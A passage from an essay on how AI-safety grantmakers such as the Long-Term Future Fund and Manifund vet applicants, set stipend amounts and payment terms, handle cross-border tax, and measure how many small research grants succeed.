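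An obvious remedy is for funders to share what they know. Stein-Perlman recommends asking grantmakers and experts who may have seen something you haven't. Zhang saw several obstacles to this. Some information is confidential, explanations take time, and people may not apply if they expect funders to pass on criticism of them. One funder's doubts can also spread until every funder rejects the same person for the same mistaken reason. Zhang once began looking into minor concerns about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already funded the person, apparently without making the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to matter, and Zhang concluded that caution is sometimes not worth it.

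Someone from Manifund replied that funders should worry more about missing a huge success than about making bad grants. They compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them yields +600, and a strict filter might reject the valuable one. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, for a total of −1,000, so careful selection is essential. The writer thought the first set was more realistic. Another commenter was less sure, because a reckless grantee can damage a whole field, whereas a start-up investor can lose only the money invested.

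For six months of ordinary technical research by one person, the first set is probably closer to the truth, because the most likely loss is the stipend. Many such applicants may also be new to every funder, which would leave less hidden information to worry about. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated in 2023 that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs.

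The best compromise is for funders to share facts about applicants but not their opinions of the applications. A second funder needs to know that an earlier grant produced nothing, or that an applicant faked data. It gains much less from hearing that the first funder found an idea unexciting, and sharing that opinion deprives an applicant with an unusual idea of an independent second chance. Zhang did something similar with technical grants, asking Open Philanthropy for facts about a project while giving little weight to its overall opinion.

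### A worked example

Nora, an invented applicant, is a former software engineer who wants $36,000 for six months of research. She plans to test whether lie detectors for language models still work after a model is trained further. These detectors use a model's internal activity to predict whether its statements are false. She has no papers or research degree, but she has reproduced one published detector in her spare time and talks to a safety researcher every two weeks.

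| Check | Evaluator's time | What the evaluator learns | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application and confirm her identity | 30 minutes | The question is clear, but she lists three experiments in no order | Undecided |
| Run her code and read her write-up | 1 hour | The code works, and she reports a case where the detector failed | Towards funding |
| Ask a specialist about the plan | 45 minutes | Somebody has already published one of the experiments | Slightly against |
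| Talk to Nora | 45 minutes | She knew about the paper, and can say which experiment she would do first and what would make her stop | Towards funding |
| Call her mentor | 30 minutes | He finds her careful but slow, and will keep advising her | Little change |
| Ask another fund for facts | 30 minutes | It gave her $8,000 last year and never received any results | Could reverse the decision |

A rough estimate of the hourly cost adds little. If Nora works 25 productive hours a week for 26 weeks, the grant buys 650 hours at about $55 each. By Gleave's standard, that is a good price for a typical junior researcher but too much for someone whose time is worth a quarter as much. The evaluator still has to decide which description fits Nora better.

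The missing results matter most, so the evaluator asks Nora about them. If she sends dated notes showing that the experiment failed and why, the evaluator should fund her, since a properly recorded failure is evidence that she can do research. If she has no explanation, the evaluator should turn her down, even though all the other answers are the same in both cases. If the other fund had said only that it rejected her when money was short, that would not be a reason to change the decision.

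Asking the other fund first could have saved most of the work if Nora had no good answer, but the evaluator would then have read her code with somebody else's doubts in mind. A test task might take the evaluator another two hours to set and mark, and take Nora a day to complete. It would be worthwhile only if the evaluator suspected that she didn't understand her own code, and the conversation should already have shown whether she did.

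These checks take four hours. A reader of Becker's account guessed that a regrantor spends about six hours on each grant made and one on each application considered but not funded, which comes to 64 hours for Becker's caseload. Becker's own estimate was 59 hours, excluding extra time spent for enjoyment and practice. A large fund couldn't check every applicant this thoroughly. At its busiest, the Long-Term Future Fund had only about three hours per application, including paperwork.

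Zhang argued against spending that long even on most borderline cases. More work usually shows that such a grant is slightly above or below the funding bar, so a wrong decision does little harm. The exception is an application that could turn out very well or very badly, if further checking can reveal which. Nora's application becomes worth another email once the evaluator hears about the missing results.

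## Setting the amount, the payment terms and the follow-up

After deciding to back someone like Nora, a funder has to settle how much to pay, how to pay it and what to ask for in return. These choices are hardest for a grant of about $40,000, which is enough to live on for a while but too small to justify much administration. Bergal and colleagues list two $40,000 grants from autumn 2022, each a six-month research stipend for one person.

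### How much to pay

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund often aimed to pay grantees about 70% of what they would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to work. Caleb Parikh describes the method in an appendix to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A manager estimated the industry salary, compared 70% of it with the request, and approved the request if the two were close. Otherwise, the manager considered changing the amount based on factors such as the applicant's record.

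Under this rule, $40,000 would last six months for somebody who could earn about $114,000 a year, but less than three and a half months for somebody with a $200,000 job offer. Parikh wanted the discount to save money and deter people who were mainly after cash, without demanding a huge sacrifice from researchers, some of whom could earn over $400,000 at AI companies. One reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a fund can't offer.

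Benchmarking stipends to industry pay gives the most money to people with the best-paid alternatives, regardless of the value of their research, and makes stipends very uneven. One person received $6,000 for six months of study and research that included starting a group in Buenos Aires, while another received $69,940 for six months of work on AI governance.

Managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so applicants who underestimated their costs could end up with too little money. *Things for grant applicants to remember about living* lists costs that newcomers tend to forget, including health insurance, loan repayments and the employer's share of social contributions, which self-employed people usually pay themselves. In a 2023 proposal on Manifund, a researcher budgeted $24,000 for three months and set aside 35% for tax and 5% as a buffer. With the same split,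 a six-month grant of $40,000 would leave $24,000, or $4,000 a month. A funder that compares the full $40,000 with half a year's salary will therefore overestimate how well it is paying.

### How long to fund

The same $40,000 could support a frugal researcher for a year at $3,333 a month. A longer grant gives a newcomer time to change plans and more time before applying for money again, but it commits the funder for longer.

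A funder can also start with a much smaller grant. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* says that the funds sometimes paid for a few weeks of planning, after which the applicant could ask for more. This suits someone with a good record but no clear project. It makes less sense for an applicant who already has a first experiment ready, because a second application would take time and the funder would learn little from it.

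### Computing costs

Computing needs vary so much that they are hard to include in a standard stipend. Bergal and colleagues list $11,300 for further training of language models, with no living costs, and a single grant of $50,182 that covered both a one-year stipend and computing.

A single sum for living costs and compute lets the grantee move money to whatever runs short, but every dollar spent on compute then leaves less for rent or savings, which may tempt them to run too few experiments. Separating the two amounts can also affect tax. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* explains that many countries treat a grant as taxable income if it is the recipient's main source of income, but often don't require people to declare money that pays only for project expenses.

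Compute credits don't compete with living costs, but they tie the researcher to one company's service. In a $40,000 grant, a few thousand dollars of compute for a pilot experiment would usually be enough, provided the researcher has a quick way to ask for more. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant paid for the chips used for a published benchmark.

### One payment or instalments

The Long-Term Future Fund rarely split a grant into payments that depended on progress. One of its staff said in 2024 that the fund had done so before and was discussing it with several applicants. But working out the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which typically awards from $10,000 to over $300,000, reserves this option for longer or more expensive projects.

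A rough calculation supports that policy. Suppose staging a grant takes an evaluator ten extra hours to agree and check the criteria, and each hour is worth $200. Staging then costs $2,000 per grant, so a funder that holds back half of a $40,000 grant breaks even if one grant in ten has clearly failed by the halfway point. Research seldom fails that clearly in three months, and a grantee who expects an inspection may choose an easier experiment. A grantee with only three months' money also can't safely sign a six-month lease.

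Funders can instead pay instalments on fixed dates, which requires no criteria for releasing the money and limits the loss if a grantee quits. One grantee expected weekly payments for six months of alignment research but received the whole grant at once, about £40,000, which matched their life savings. They felt angry because years of penny-pinching suddenly seemed pointless, and they knew that the only penalty for producing nothing would be losing future funding. They had been unable to write for months and organised a retreat instead. Instalments might have lessened the shock, but the grantee's main problem was doubt that the writing would help anyone.

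### What the grantee signs

Every grantee of the Long-Term Future Fund signed an agreement that covered the purpose of the grant, record-keeping, prohibited uses and the fund's right to recover money. Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, in a version signed in March 2026, requires recipients to use the money only for the named project, get written approval for any substantial change, and return whatever is left at the end. They must also make funded research public and give the charity a licence to publish it. Recipients are not employees and pay their own taxes.

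These terms protect the charity but don't specify what the grantee has to achieve. The description attached to that agreement is one sentence about a software library for studying the inside of AI models, and the questions about goals, budget and team are blank. The sentence is in the past tense, so the regrantor may have been paying for finished work, in which case the missing answers matter little. If the grant were for six months of new research, nobody could fairly judge progress without them.

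The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is stricter. Its sample agreement has separate annexes for the funded activities, performance measures, long-term outcomes and eligible spending. That detail makes disputes easier to settle, but a lone researcher would have to renegotiate the terms whenever an early result changed the plan. For a $40,000 grant, a funder could attach the half-page statement of aims to the agreement and require the grantee to explain changes but not to get permission for them.

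### What the grantee reports

Grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund submitted progress reports every six months, which the fund's managers used when considering further grants. The fund also tried open office hours, where some grantees gave updates and asked for advice. Manifund can ask for a report every six months and another at the end. Foresight Institute asks for brief, regular updates on spending and agreed milestones.

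If a grantee with a six-month stipend reports every six months, the first report arrives when the money has run out. It can inform a decision about renewal, but it comes too late to fix problems with the project. A report of three or four paragraphs after the third month would give a mentor or manager time to help, as long as somebody reads it. More frequent reports would take time from the research and encourage grantees to claim progress every week.

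Reports can also save the funder money. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) describes a student who used a grant to do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He reported several publications and offers from four of six PhD programs. He would also graduate three months early, so he didn't need the full amount.

### When a funder can ask for money back

The fund's terms often allowed it to recover a grant if progress was unsatisfactory. But a staff member describing the fund's practice in 2024 was nervous about doing this unless both sides had agreed at the start what satisfactory progress meant. Recovering money that a grantee had spent on something else seemed much fairer to the staff member. Grantees often raised problems themselves, by asking to change the purpose of a grant or offering to return the remaining money.

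Manifund can also demand repayment for poor progress, but only up to the unspent balance. This limit keeps researchers from going into debt over an honest failure, but it also means Manifund can recover less as the grant goes on. If a $40,000 stipend is spent at $6,667 a month, only about $6,700 remains after five months.

One commenter proposed that the fund treat a grant as misused if the grantee produced nothing and had not put in a reasonable number of hours for the money. This test is easy to apply and doesn't penalize grantees for bad luck. It requires some record of the work, so a funder using it should ask for dated notes from the start.

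### The $100,000 video game

All these terms came up in a dispute over a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI that neither resists being switched off nor provokes people to switch it off.

Almost two years later, a critic on the EA Forum searched for the game and found no sign of it outside the fund's records. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic argued that even a finished game would have added little, since Robert Miles had explained the problem in popular videos in 2017, and that the same money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives. Children's health was outside the fund's remit, though its donors could have given the money to that cause instead. The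 critic also reported many worse cases but did not list them, so readers can't tell from this one how common such failures were.

The manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it again. They noted that the creator might still publish something, and that in mid-2022 the fund had plenty of money and few good projects to spend it on. The manager still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety. They argued that most early-stage start-ups produce nothing either, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates.

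The analogy makes a failed project less surprising, but it doesn't justify the payment terms. Start-up investors usually put in a little money first and more once they have seen a product. Another commenter added that nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but a funder should be fairly confident that the game will exist.

The fund had not paid in stages. Its staff later conceded that doing so might have been a good idea, and said they would probably tie payments to concrete criteria for a similar project. If the fund had first paid $30,000 for a playable prototype, it could have kept the remaining $70,000 if no prototype appeared. At the earlier cost of $2,000, staging saves money overall if more than about one such project in 35 fails at the first stage. Even if an evaluator's hour were worth $1,000, the threshold would be only one in seven.

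A prototype would not have settled whether games can influence anyone. A second manager pointed to a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which drew more than 450,000 players in 11 days. The manager could trace no long-term effect from it, though the evaluator knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game.

The staff member believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, so the fund had no clear misuse to justify recovering the money. It also had no agreed definition of satisfactory progress.

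### Paying people in other countries

A charity can fund another charity fairly easily, but paying an individual raises questions about public benefit, tax and foreign law. Small-grant programs therefore work through fiscal sponsors. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, works through Effective Ventures, and Manifund works through Manifold for Charity.

A researcher can also receive a grant through a virtual institute, a nonprofit that administers grants for researchers working in different places. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, a board member of one such institute, IGDORE, said that virtual institutes usually charge less than universities and can act as a formal employer, which helps with healthcare and benefits. An American researcher had calculated that self-employment left them better off, even before counting the institute's fee.

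Tax can take a large share of a cross-border grant. A grantee in Ireland reported that an American charity must withhold 30% of a grant to a foreign recipient who doesn't submit Form W-8BEN. That would be $12,000 of a $40,000 grant. The grantee claimed an exemption under the US-Ireland tax treaty because the work would take place outside the United States. They expected to pay ordinary Irish income tax instead. They had only just sent the form and had no legal training, so their account isn't a reliable guide for others.

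Tax rules also differ between grantees' home countries. A tax lawyer told a grantee in Brazil that a research grant was exempt because the funder received no service in return. Australia's exemption for scholarships covers only full-time students. In Sweden, according to one person who knew the rules, a stipend is tax-free only if the funder pays it all at once, so a funder who pays in instalments as a precaution could leave the grantee owing tax.

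American recipients may have to report a grant as income even if they receive no tax form. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, sends them no form but warns them of this. EA Funds offered informal tax guides for four countries, last reviewed between 2019 and 2021, and told applicants to budget for a tax adviser, which is worth the cost for a $40,000 grant.

### Living from one grant to the next

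The researcher with the $24,000 budget was already between grants and wanted three months of funding to cover the wait for answers from three other funders. Experienced researchers face the same gaps. Abram Demski lost his job in 2024 when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its team for theoretical work on AI agents. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that discussions before the closure, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year.

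A funding gap can also end a career in the field. The programmer rmoehn lived in southern Japan on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without funding. Nine months of support from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano ran out in January 2020, and two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, turned down requests for more. A research camp had accepted rmoehn, who could not find money for the three months it would take. Rmoehn considered spending three months on machine learning and returning to the field later, but the pandemic had begun and a software job was safer (*I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn, 2020).

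More money would have let rmoehn continue, but money alone might not have been enough. Rmoehn regretted chasing results and jobs before learning the basics, and thought a patient mentor in 2016 would have helped a great deal. Job applications took up to a week each, which left less time for research.

Short grants may keep people with families from applying at all. In *Grantees, how do you structure your finances and career*, a mid-career writer could see how a one-year grant might suit a new graduate, but not how anyone could raise children on a series of them. Some grantees prefer the freedom of a short grant. One, who had a £40,000 grant, lived on a canal boat and had chosen six months over twelve to avoid overcommitting.

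The Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected most grants to be one-off and applied a stricter test to renewals. Adam Gleave, then a manager, hoped that people whom employers had considered too risky to hire would use the funded period to produce work they could show them. But one participant in the 2020 session feared that without lasting support, people would abandon unusual research for safer work at universities and established organisations.

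A funder can reduce the damage without promising years of support. It could ask for the short progress report in the fourth month of a six-month grant and decide on renewal by the fifth, so that the grantee has at least a month's notice. It could also pay for a seventh month, about $6,700 on a $40,000 stipend, while the grantee looks for a job or another grant. On the same budget, the extra month would mean funding about one fewer person in every seven.

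## Measuring how many grants succeeded

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants in nine years. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) appears to be the only published count of how many succeeded, and it covers 23 of them, less than 3%. Sempere, who works on forecasting and evaluation, was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done something similar.

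### Sempere's review

Sempere looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the grantees had had about two years to produce something. He read the fund's published reasons for each grant, then briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for results. He worked mostly alone because consulting more people would have taken much more effort and because he wanted to find out how much an outsider could learn this way.

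He judged each grant by whether the grantee had achieved what the fund hoped for, or something about as valuable after a change of plan.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 26% | 22% |
| About as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 22% | 18% |
| Below hopes | 3 | $80,000 | 13% | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% | 14% |
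| Too little information to judge | 6 | $287,900 | 26% | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 | 100% | 100% |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had a conflict of interest. He also declined to judge grantees if people had given him private information about them without knowing that he might later write an evaluation.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One concerns a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, and he asked the organiser for permission before publishing it. The organiser told him that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, and that it had since become financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere found the centre hard to evaluate because its website was in Russian. He thought the case for its impact was about as good as it had been three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful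 as expected", a rating that depended largely on the organiser's own account.

### What the success rate could be

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. They received only 41% of the money, because the grants with very little information were the largest on average. Those grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the eleven successes.

The result depends heavily on what happened to those six grants.

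| Assumption about the six unclear grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 48% | 41% |
| Left out of the calculation | 65% | 63% |
| All succeeded | 74% | 76% |

Including the five grants that Sempere left out would widen the range further, to between 39% (if they and the unclear grants all failed) and 79% (if they all succeeded).

Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information about a grant as a sign that it had failed. When he followed up on some grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. So the 48% figure is probably a little low, if his other ratings are right.

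But the lack of a public trace is still some evidence that a project failed, as he argued in his EA Forum question *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* People often write about their successes, while most failed projects end without a public write-up. Suppose that half of all projects succeed, and that 70% of the successes and 20% of the failures leave a public trace. Then only 27% of the projects without a trace succeeded. At that rate, one or two of the six unclear grants would have succeeded, for an overall success rate of about 55%. The percentages in this example are invented, but any plausible figures would give a result between the two extremes.

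The sample is also small. If the 23 grants were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and all six unclear grants had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 29% to 67%. That range accounts for chance, but not for mistakes in the ratings or for the grants coming from two neighbouring rounds rather than the fund's whole history. Readers pointed out in 2021 that the fund had changed a good deal since 2018, and it changed much more afterwards.

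Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%, without showing how he arrived at it. His upper figure is close to the 41% share by money. He may also have discounted some grants that merely went as expected.

None of these percentages measures whether the work lasted. A conference could count as a success if it took place as planned, and conference and workshop organisers generally delivered what they had planned. Two years was barely long enough for Sempere to see whether anything would last. He had to infer the fund managers' expectations from their published reasons, some of which he found opaque, and nobody else rated the same grants independently.

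Some of the grants were also not for AI safety research. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) lists grants for a one-day biosecurity summit and a two-year postdoctoral position at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism. Sempere's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often independent safety researchers succeed.

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to perform much better. Most individuals with a research direction produced visible results, and the rest seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he warned that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. The sample included only one grant for training, so it provides almost no evidence about the career-change grants that later became common.

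One reader of the private, grant-by-grant version found few surprises in it and thought that regular users of LessWrong and the EA Forum could have guessed most of the ratings from the list of names. If so, a quick public search mainly confirms grantees' reputations, and a reviewer would have to investigate further to find a success or failure that nobody knew about.

### Whether a fund can succeed too often

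Sempere found his 30–40% figure intuitively disappointing, though he allowed that it might reflect the right amount of risk for a fund that practises hits-based giving. One commenter instead thought the results seemed so good that the fund might not be taking enough risk, but wasn't sure they would still think so after another hour's reflection.

The argument behind this reaction is that a few grants may account for most of a fund's value. Managers who avoid anything that looks strange will also reject some projects that could have been enormously valuable, so their fund will have many modest successes but produce less value overall.

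Three hypothetical funds show when this is true. Each makes 20 grants of $40,000. A modest success, such as a paper that other researchers use, is worth 1 point, and a rare large success, such as an important new research organisation, is worth 50.

| Fund | Chance of a modest success | Chance of a large success | Success rate | Expected points from 20 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 0% | 70% | 14 |
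| Bold | 20% | 4% | 24% | 44 |
| Weak | 24% | 0% | 24% | 5 |

The bold fund is expected to do three times as much good as the cautious one, although its grants fail more than twice as often. So the commenter could be right about a fund with a high success rate. But a low success rate isn't evidence that managers are taking good risks, because the weak fund has the same success rate as the bold one and achieves very little.

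A reviewer could try to tell the bold fund from the weak one by looking for large successes. However, the bold fund has a 44% chance of making 20 grants without one, and it would then look just like the weak fund.

The bold fund's managers might also be wrong about the odds. If the chance of a large success were 1% and not 4%, the fund's expected total would fall to 14 points, no better than the cautious fund's. The managers would rarely discover the mistake from 20 grants, since a fund with a 1% chance per grant would have no large successes 82% of the time. Over 820 grants the difference would be obvious, because the fund could expect about 33 large successes at 4% but only about 8 at 1%. Reviewers could therefore learn something about the Long-Term Future Fund's appetite for risk from its whole record, but not from 23 grants.

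The reviewer would also need to record how large each success was. Sempere's top category covers both a grant that slightly exceeded modest hopes and one that transformed a field. A commenter observed that his table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the total value, and that this grant could even have fallen short of very high hopes. Sempere agreed that he should have used more categories.

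Another reader thought the table was better evidence about the managers' forecasting than about their success. Excluding the unclear cases, six grants did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse. That balance suggests that the managers' expectations were realistic, at least as Sempere understood them. But a fund that expects little and achieves little is also well calibrated, so donors can't tell from this balance whether the expected results were worth paying for.

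### Giving What We Can's evaluation

When Giving What We Can was deciding in 2023 whether to recommend the Long-Term Future Fund to donors, it mainly assessed how well the fund made decisions. According to its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), its researchers began each evaluation with a general list of questions and requested information from the organisation. They then worked out which questions would settle their decision, asked the organisation to comment on these, and investigated until they could justify an answer.

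They concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and that it could make good use of much more money. They knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They gave it their top rating and planned to split the money in a new fund of their own equally between it and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

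Giving What We Can also found that the managers needed to answer applicants faster and record more and better reasoning for their grants. It blamed both weaknesses mainly on the managers' difficulty in keeping up with a growing number of applications. Poor records also make the fund harder to evaluate later, because reviewers need to know what the managers expected in order to compare it with the results.

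The researchers averaged about ten working days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. They had conflicts of interest, since Giving What We Can and EA Funds both belonged to Effective Ventures at the time. Their access to information was limited, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund had not prepared for this kind of scrutiny, and they lacked deep expertise in the subjects it funded.

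Some problems would have remained even with more time. Michael Townsend wrote the reports on both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview. The Longview report, *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), explains why results in this field are hard to judge. Experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, much of the work is too new to have a record, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Townsend thought the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes than Longview did, but did not conclude from this that Longview's grants were better value. The researchers found no justifiable reason to prefer one fund over the other.

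The top rating was therefore a judgment, based mostly on process, that donors had no clearly better place to give. Giving What We Can's summary doesn't estimate how many of the fund's grants succeeded. The way it presented its recommendations had led one reader to assume that the evidence for the Long-Term Future Fund was comparable to that for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities after detailed cost-effectiveness analysis. The reader suggested labelling the riskier recommendations. Townsend, who had left by then, replied that a donor worried about AI might reasonably choose a less thoroughly vetted fund, and that warning labels could make such funds look worse than they were. Both points are reasonable, but the "top-rated" label alone doesn't show donors how strong the evidence is.

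### The ACX Grants follow-ups

Scott Alexander's ACX Grants is a useful comparison because it also makes fairly small grants after a light review, and Alexander has twice published their outcomes. Most of its projects are unrelated to AI, in areas such as drug development, animal welfare and voting reform.

Alexander announced the first grants in late 2021 and asked for updates a year later. Grantees rated their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* lists 40 projects, 33 of them with a public rating. Twenty-eight of those 33 ratings (85%) were at least 5, and the average for all projects, including some private ones, was 6.5.

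That is far above Sempere's 48%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The ACX grantees rated themselves after one year, and the list includes only those who replied. Alexander suspected that they either had underestimated their chances when applying or were now exaggerating their progress. Another possibility was that things had gone better than expected, partly because FTX's Future Fund had given several of them much larger grants.

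People also seem to have used the scale differently. One grantee chose 6 even though they had set the funded project aside, with Alexander's approval, to do bigger work in the same area. That answer makes sense if they were rating their year rather than the project.

In 2025 Alexander asked the first group for three-year updates and a second group, funded in early 2024, for one-year updates. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 projects. Thirteen of the 40 in the first group sent nothing this time, compared with four of the 33 in the second. Some requests had gone to spam folders, but grantees may also be less inclined to answer as the years pass, even though later answers would show more about whether their work lasted.

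Alexander looked up many of the missing grantees himself. One group had influenced Congress with its proposals for reforming science funding. A journal for unconventional research had published about two dozen articles and then closed, and a vaccine project's website listed nothing after 2022. Both of these last two grantees had rated their projects 6 after the first year, so these early ratings were poor predictors of whether the work would continue.

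Even a complete account of a grant can leave its outcome unclear. Alexander funded a Seattle campaign for approval voting, which lets voters support as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently to sabotage the campaign, and that reform unexpectedly won. Alexander couldn't decide whether the grant had succeeded. Another grantee published a paper, as planned, on public attitudes to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Alexander liked the paper but couldn't measure whether it would make such trials more likely.

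Alexander also tried to estimate whether the roughly $3 million spent on the two rounds had been worthwhile. Companies that grew out of the grants were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5% of them, or $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies, so if the other four fifths did equally well, they would be worth another $10 million by the same measure. He treated this only as a sanity check. One company accounts for much of the total, and the method assumes that investors' valuations can stand in for the good a charity does.

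The follow-ups were more useful for learning what to look for in an application. To Alexander's disappointment, grants to people with recognised credentials usually did better than bets on small, scrappy start-ups. Successful grantees also tended to work quickly and write clearly. When he had worried that a project would reach an interesting halfway point and then stall, he was nearly always right. Sempere found that applicants with experience of similar work did better, but an independent researcher can have that experience without credentials.

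Alexander was less sure how to interpret the apparent success of political advocacy groups. They reported impressive achievements, but lobbyists may simply be better than scientists at describing their work. Any review that relies on grantees' own reports has this problem and would tend to favour confident researchers over careful ones.

Some grantees who reported progress later received more money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 grants chosen from 654 applications, including further support for a kidney-donation campaign, an Australian AI policy group and a research centre on African cities. It also mentions what the campaign and the policy group had achieved since their earlier grants.

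### Why funders seldom review outcomes

One manager at EA Funds said it would be very surprising if never reviewing outcomes turned out to be the right choice, but the team had little time and other important things to do. Another manager expected to examine old grants mainly when the recipients applied again, since the decision would then have real consequences. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it produces a biased sample, because people who have left the field won't apply again, and neither will people whose grants led to good jobs.

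A published review can also hurt people. In *Measure is unceasing* (2021), Sempere lists five options he considered, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the totals. He published the totals and two individual assessments, one of a fairly public figure and one of the Moscow organiser. He shared the full version privately with some of the fund's managers, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful.

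His main concern was fairness. Most grantees who failed had probably taken a risk that was worth taking, and a public verdict could make them feel worse or lead others to treat them badly. Some of his ratings were also speculative, and a mistake would do the most harm to the grantee being rated. One commenter feared that public reviews would deter people from applying, especially to speculative funds, whose projects fail more often. The Long-Term Future Fund may have faced this risk, since dozens of its grantees had already opted out of its public reports.

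Another commenter argued that when a reviewer finds no results from a single project, the fair conclusion is that its outcome is unclear. A book might be missing because it was bad or because its author fell ill. The commenter was willing to draw conclusions about a whole round, though. If a reviewer expects public results from ten grants and finds none for seven, most of the seven probably failed, even though the reviewer can't say which. This is a good rule for small grants to individuals, because donors need to know how the fund performed overall and can learn that without knowing who failed.

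Reviewers with no ties to the people they are judging are also hard to find. Sempere had to leave out 5 of 28 grants. He has since evaluated applications for ACX Grants and received money from it, including $50,000 in 2025 for a disaster-forecasting team. Alexander disclosed the conflict and brought in an outside funder for that grant.

### Cheaper ways to review grants

Readers of Sempere's review and participants in later discussions suggested ways to make evaluating grants less work. One was to email every grantee a form that showed their original application and asked how far they had achieved its aims. Somebody would then check a random sample of the answers, to encourage honesty. Sempere thought a reviewer could also reuse the progress reports that grantees already submitted.

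Other suggestions dealt with privacy. A reviewer could show each grantee a draft and let them veto publication. If they did, the review would record only whether the assessment was positive or negative. Readers who wanted more detail could sign a confidentiality agreement. Sharing drafts also catches factual mistakes, though it can lead to long exchanges. To limit these, one commenter suggested setting a deadline in the first email and saying how much discussion the reviewer had time for.

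The head of EA Funds at the time floated the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation of its funds that earned more than 120 points from readers' votes on the EA Forum, whatever it concluded. This would have rewarded outsiders for doing the work, but the head recognised that forum votes are an unreliable measure of quality and that a reviewer might hesitate to criticise the organisation offering the money.

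Evaluators can make later reviews much easier by writing down what they expect. Longview's staff sometimes forecast a grantee's results when recommending a grant. Townsend compared the forecasts for one older grant with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview normally checks its forecasts only when it considers renewing a grant. For a $40,000 research stipend, two sentences would be enough, one describing a good result after two years and the other giving the evaluator's estimate of its probability, both of which Sempere had to guess.

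A reviewer could estimate the Long-Term Future Fund's success rate from a random sample of 100 grants, spending four hours on each to read the application and progress reports, search for later work and contact the grantee. At $100 an hour, this would cost $40,000, slightly less than the fund's average grant and about 0.1% of all the money it gave away. The estimate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, if enough grantees replied. Having a second person rate some of the same grants would show how much the result depended on one reviewer's opinion.

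A random sample could still miss most of the large successes. The reviewer could therefore spend five minutes on each of the remaining 720 or so grants, about 60 hours, looking only for exceptional results. This search would tend to find people who were already well known, but it would give a minimum number of large successes. The reviewer could publish the totals and describe typical failures without naming anyone.

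During the dispute over the $100,000 video game, readers of the EA Forum called for a thorough review of the fund's first seven years. No such review had appeared by the time the fund closed. When EA Funds announced the fund's successor, it called the old fund "highly impactful" and noted that many organisations had received their first money from it, but did not estimate how many of its grants had succeeded.

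The new Transformative AI Fund plans to assess impact in its quarterly reports and to count private grants in the totals. It can't have evidence of lasting work before the second half of 2028. By contrast, every grant the Long-Term Future Fund made before August 2024 was at least two years old when that fund closed.

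## Tracing lasting work back to first grants

Almost nobody has counted how many small grants succeed, so funders tend to point to the ones that clearly did. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal to donors, argues that a handful of big successes is enough to show the program is worthwhile. Its leading example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,200 from four regrantors and three years later became part of an organisation with a $160 million grant.

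### Timaeus

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and two colleagues asked for money to spend six months testing an approach they called developmental interpretability, which uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that much of this structure appears in phase transitions, fairly abrupt changes in how the network works. They reported on Manifund that they had no other funding yet but had applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

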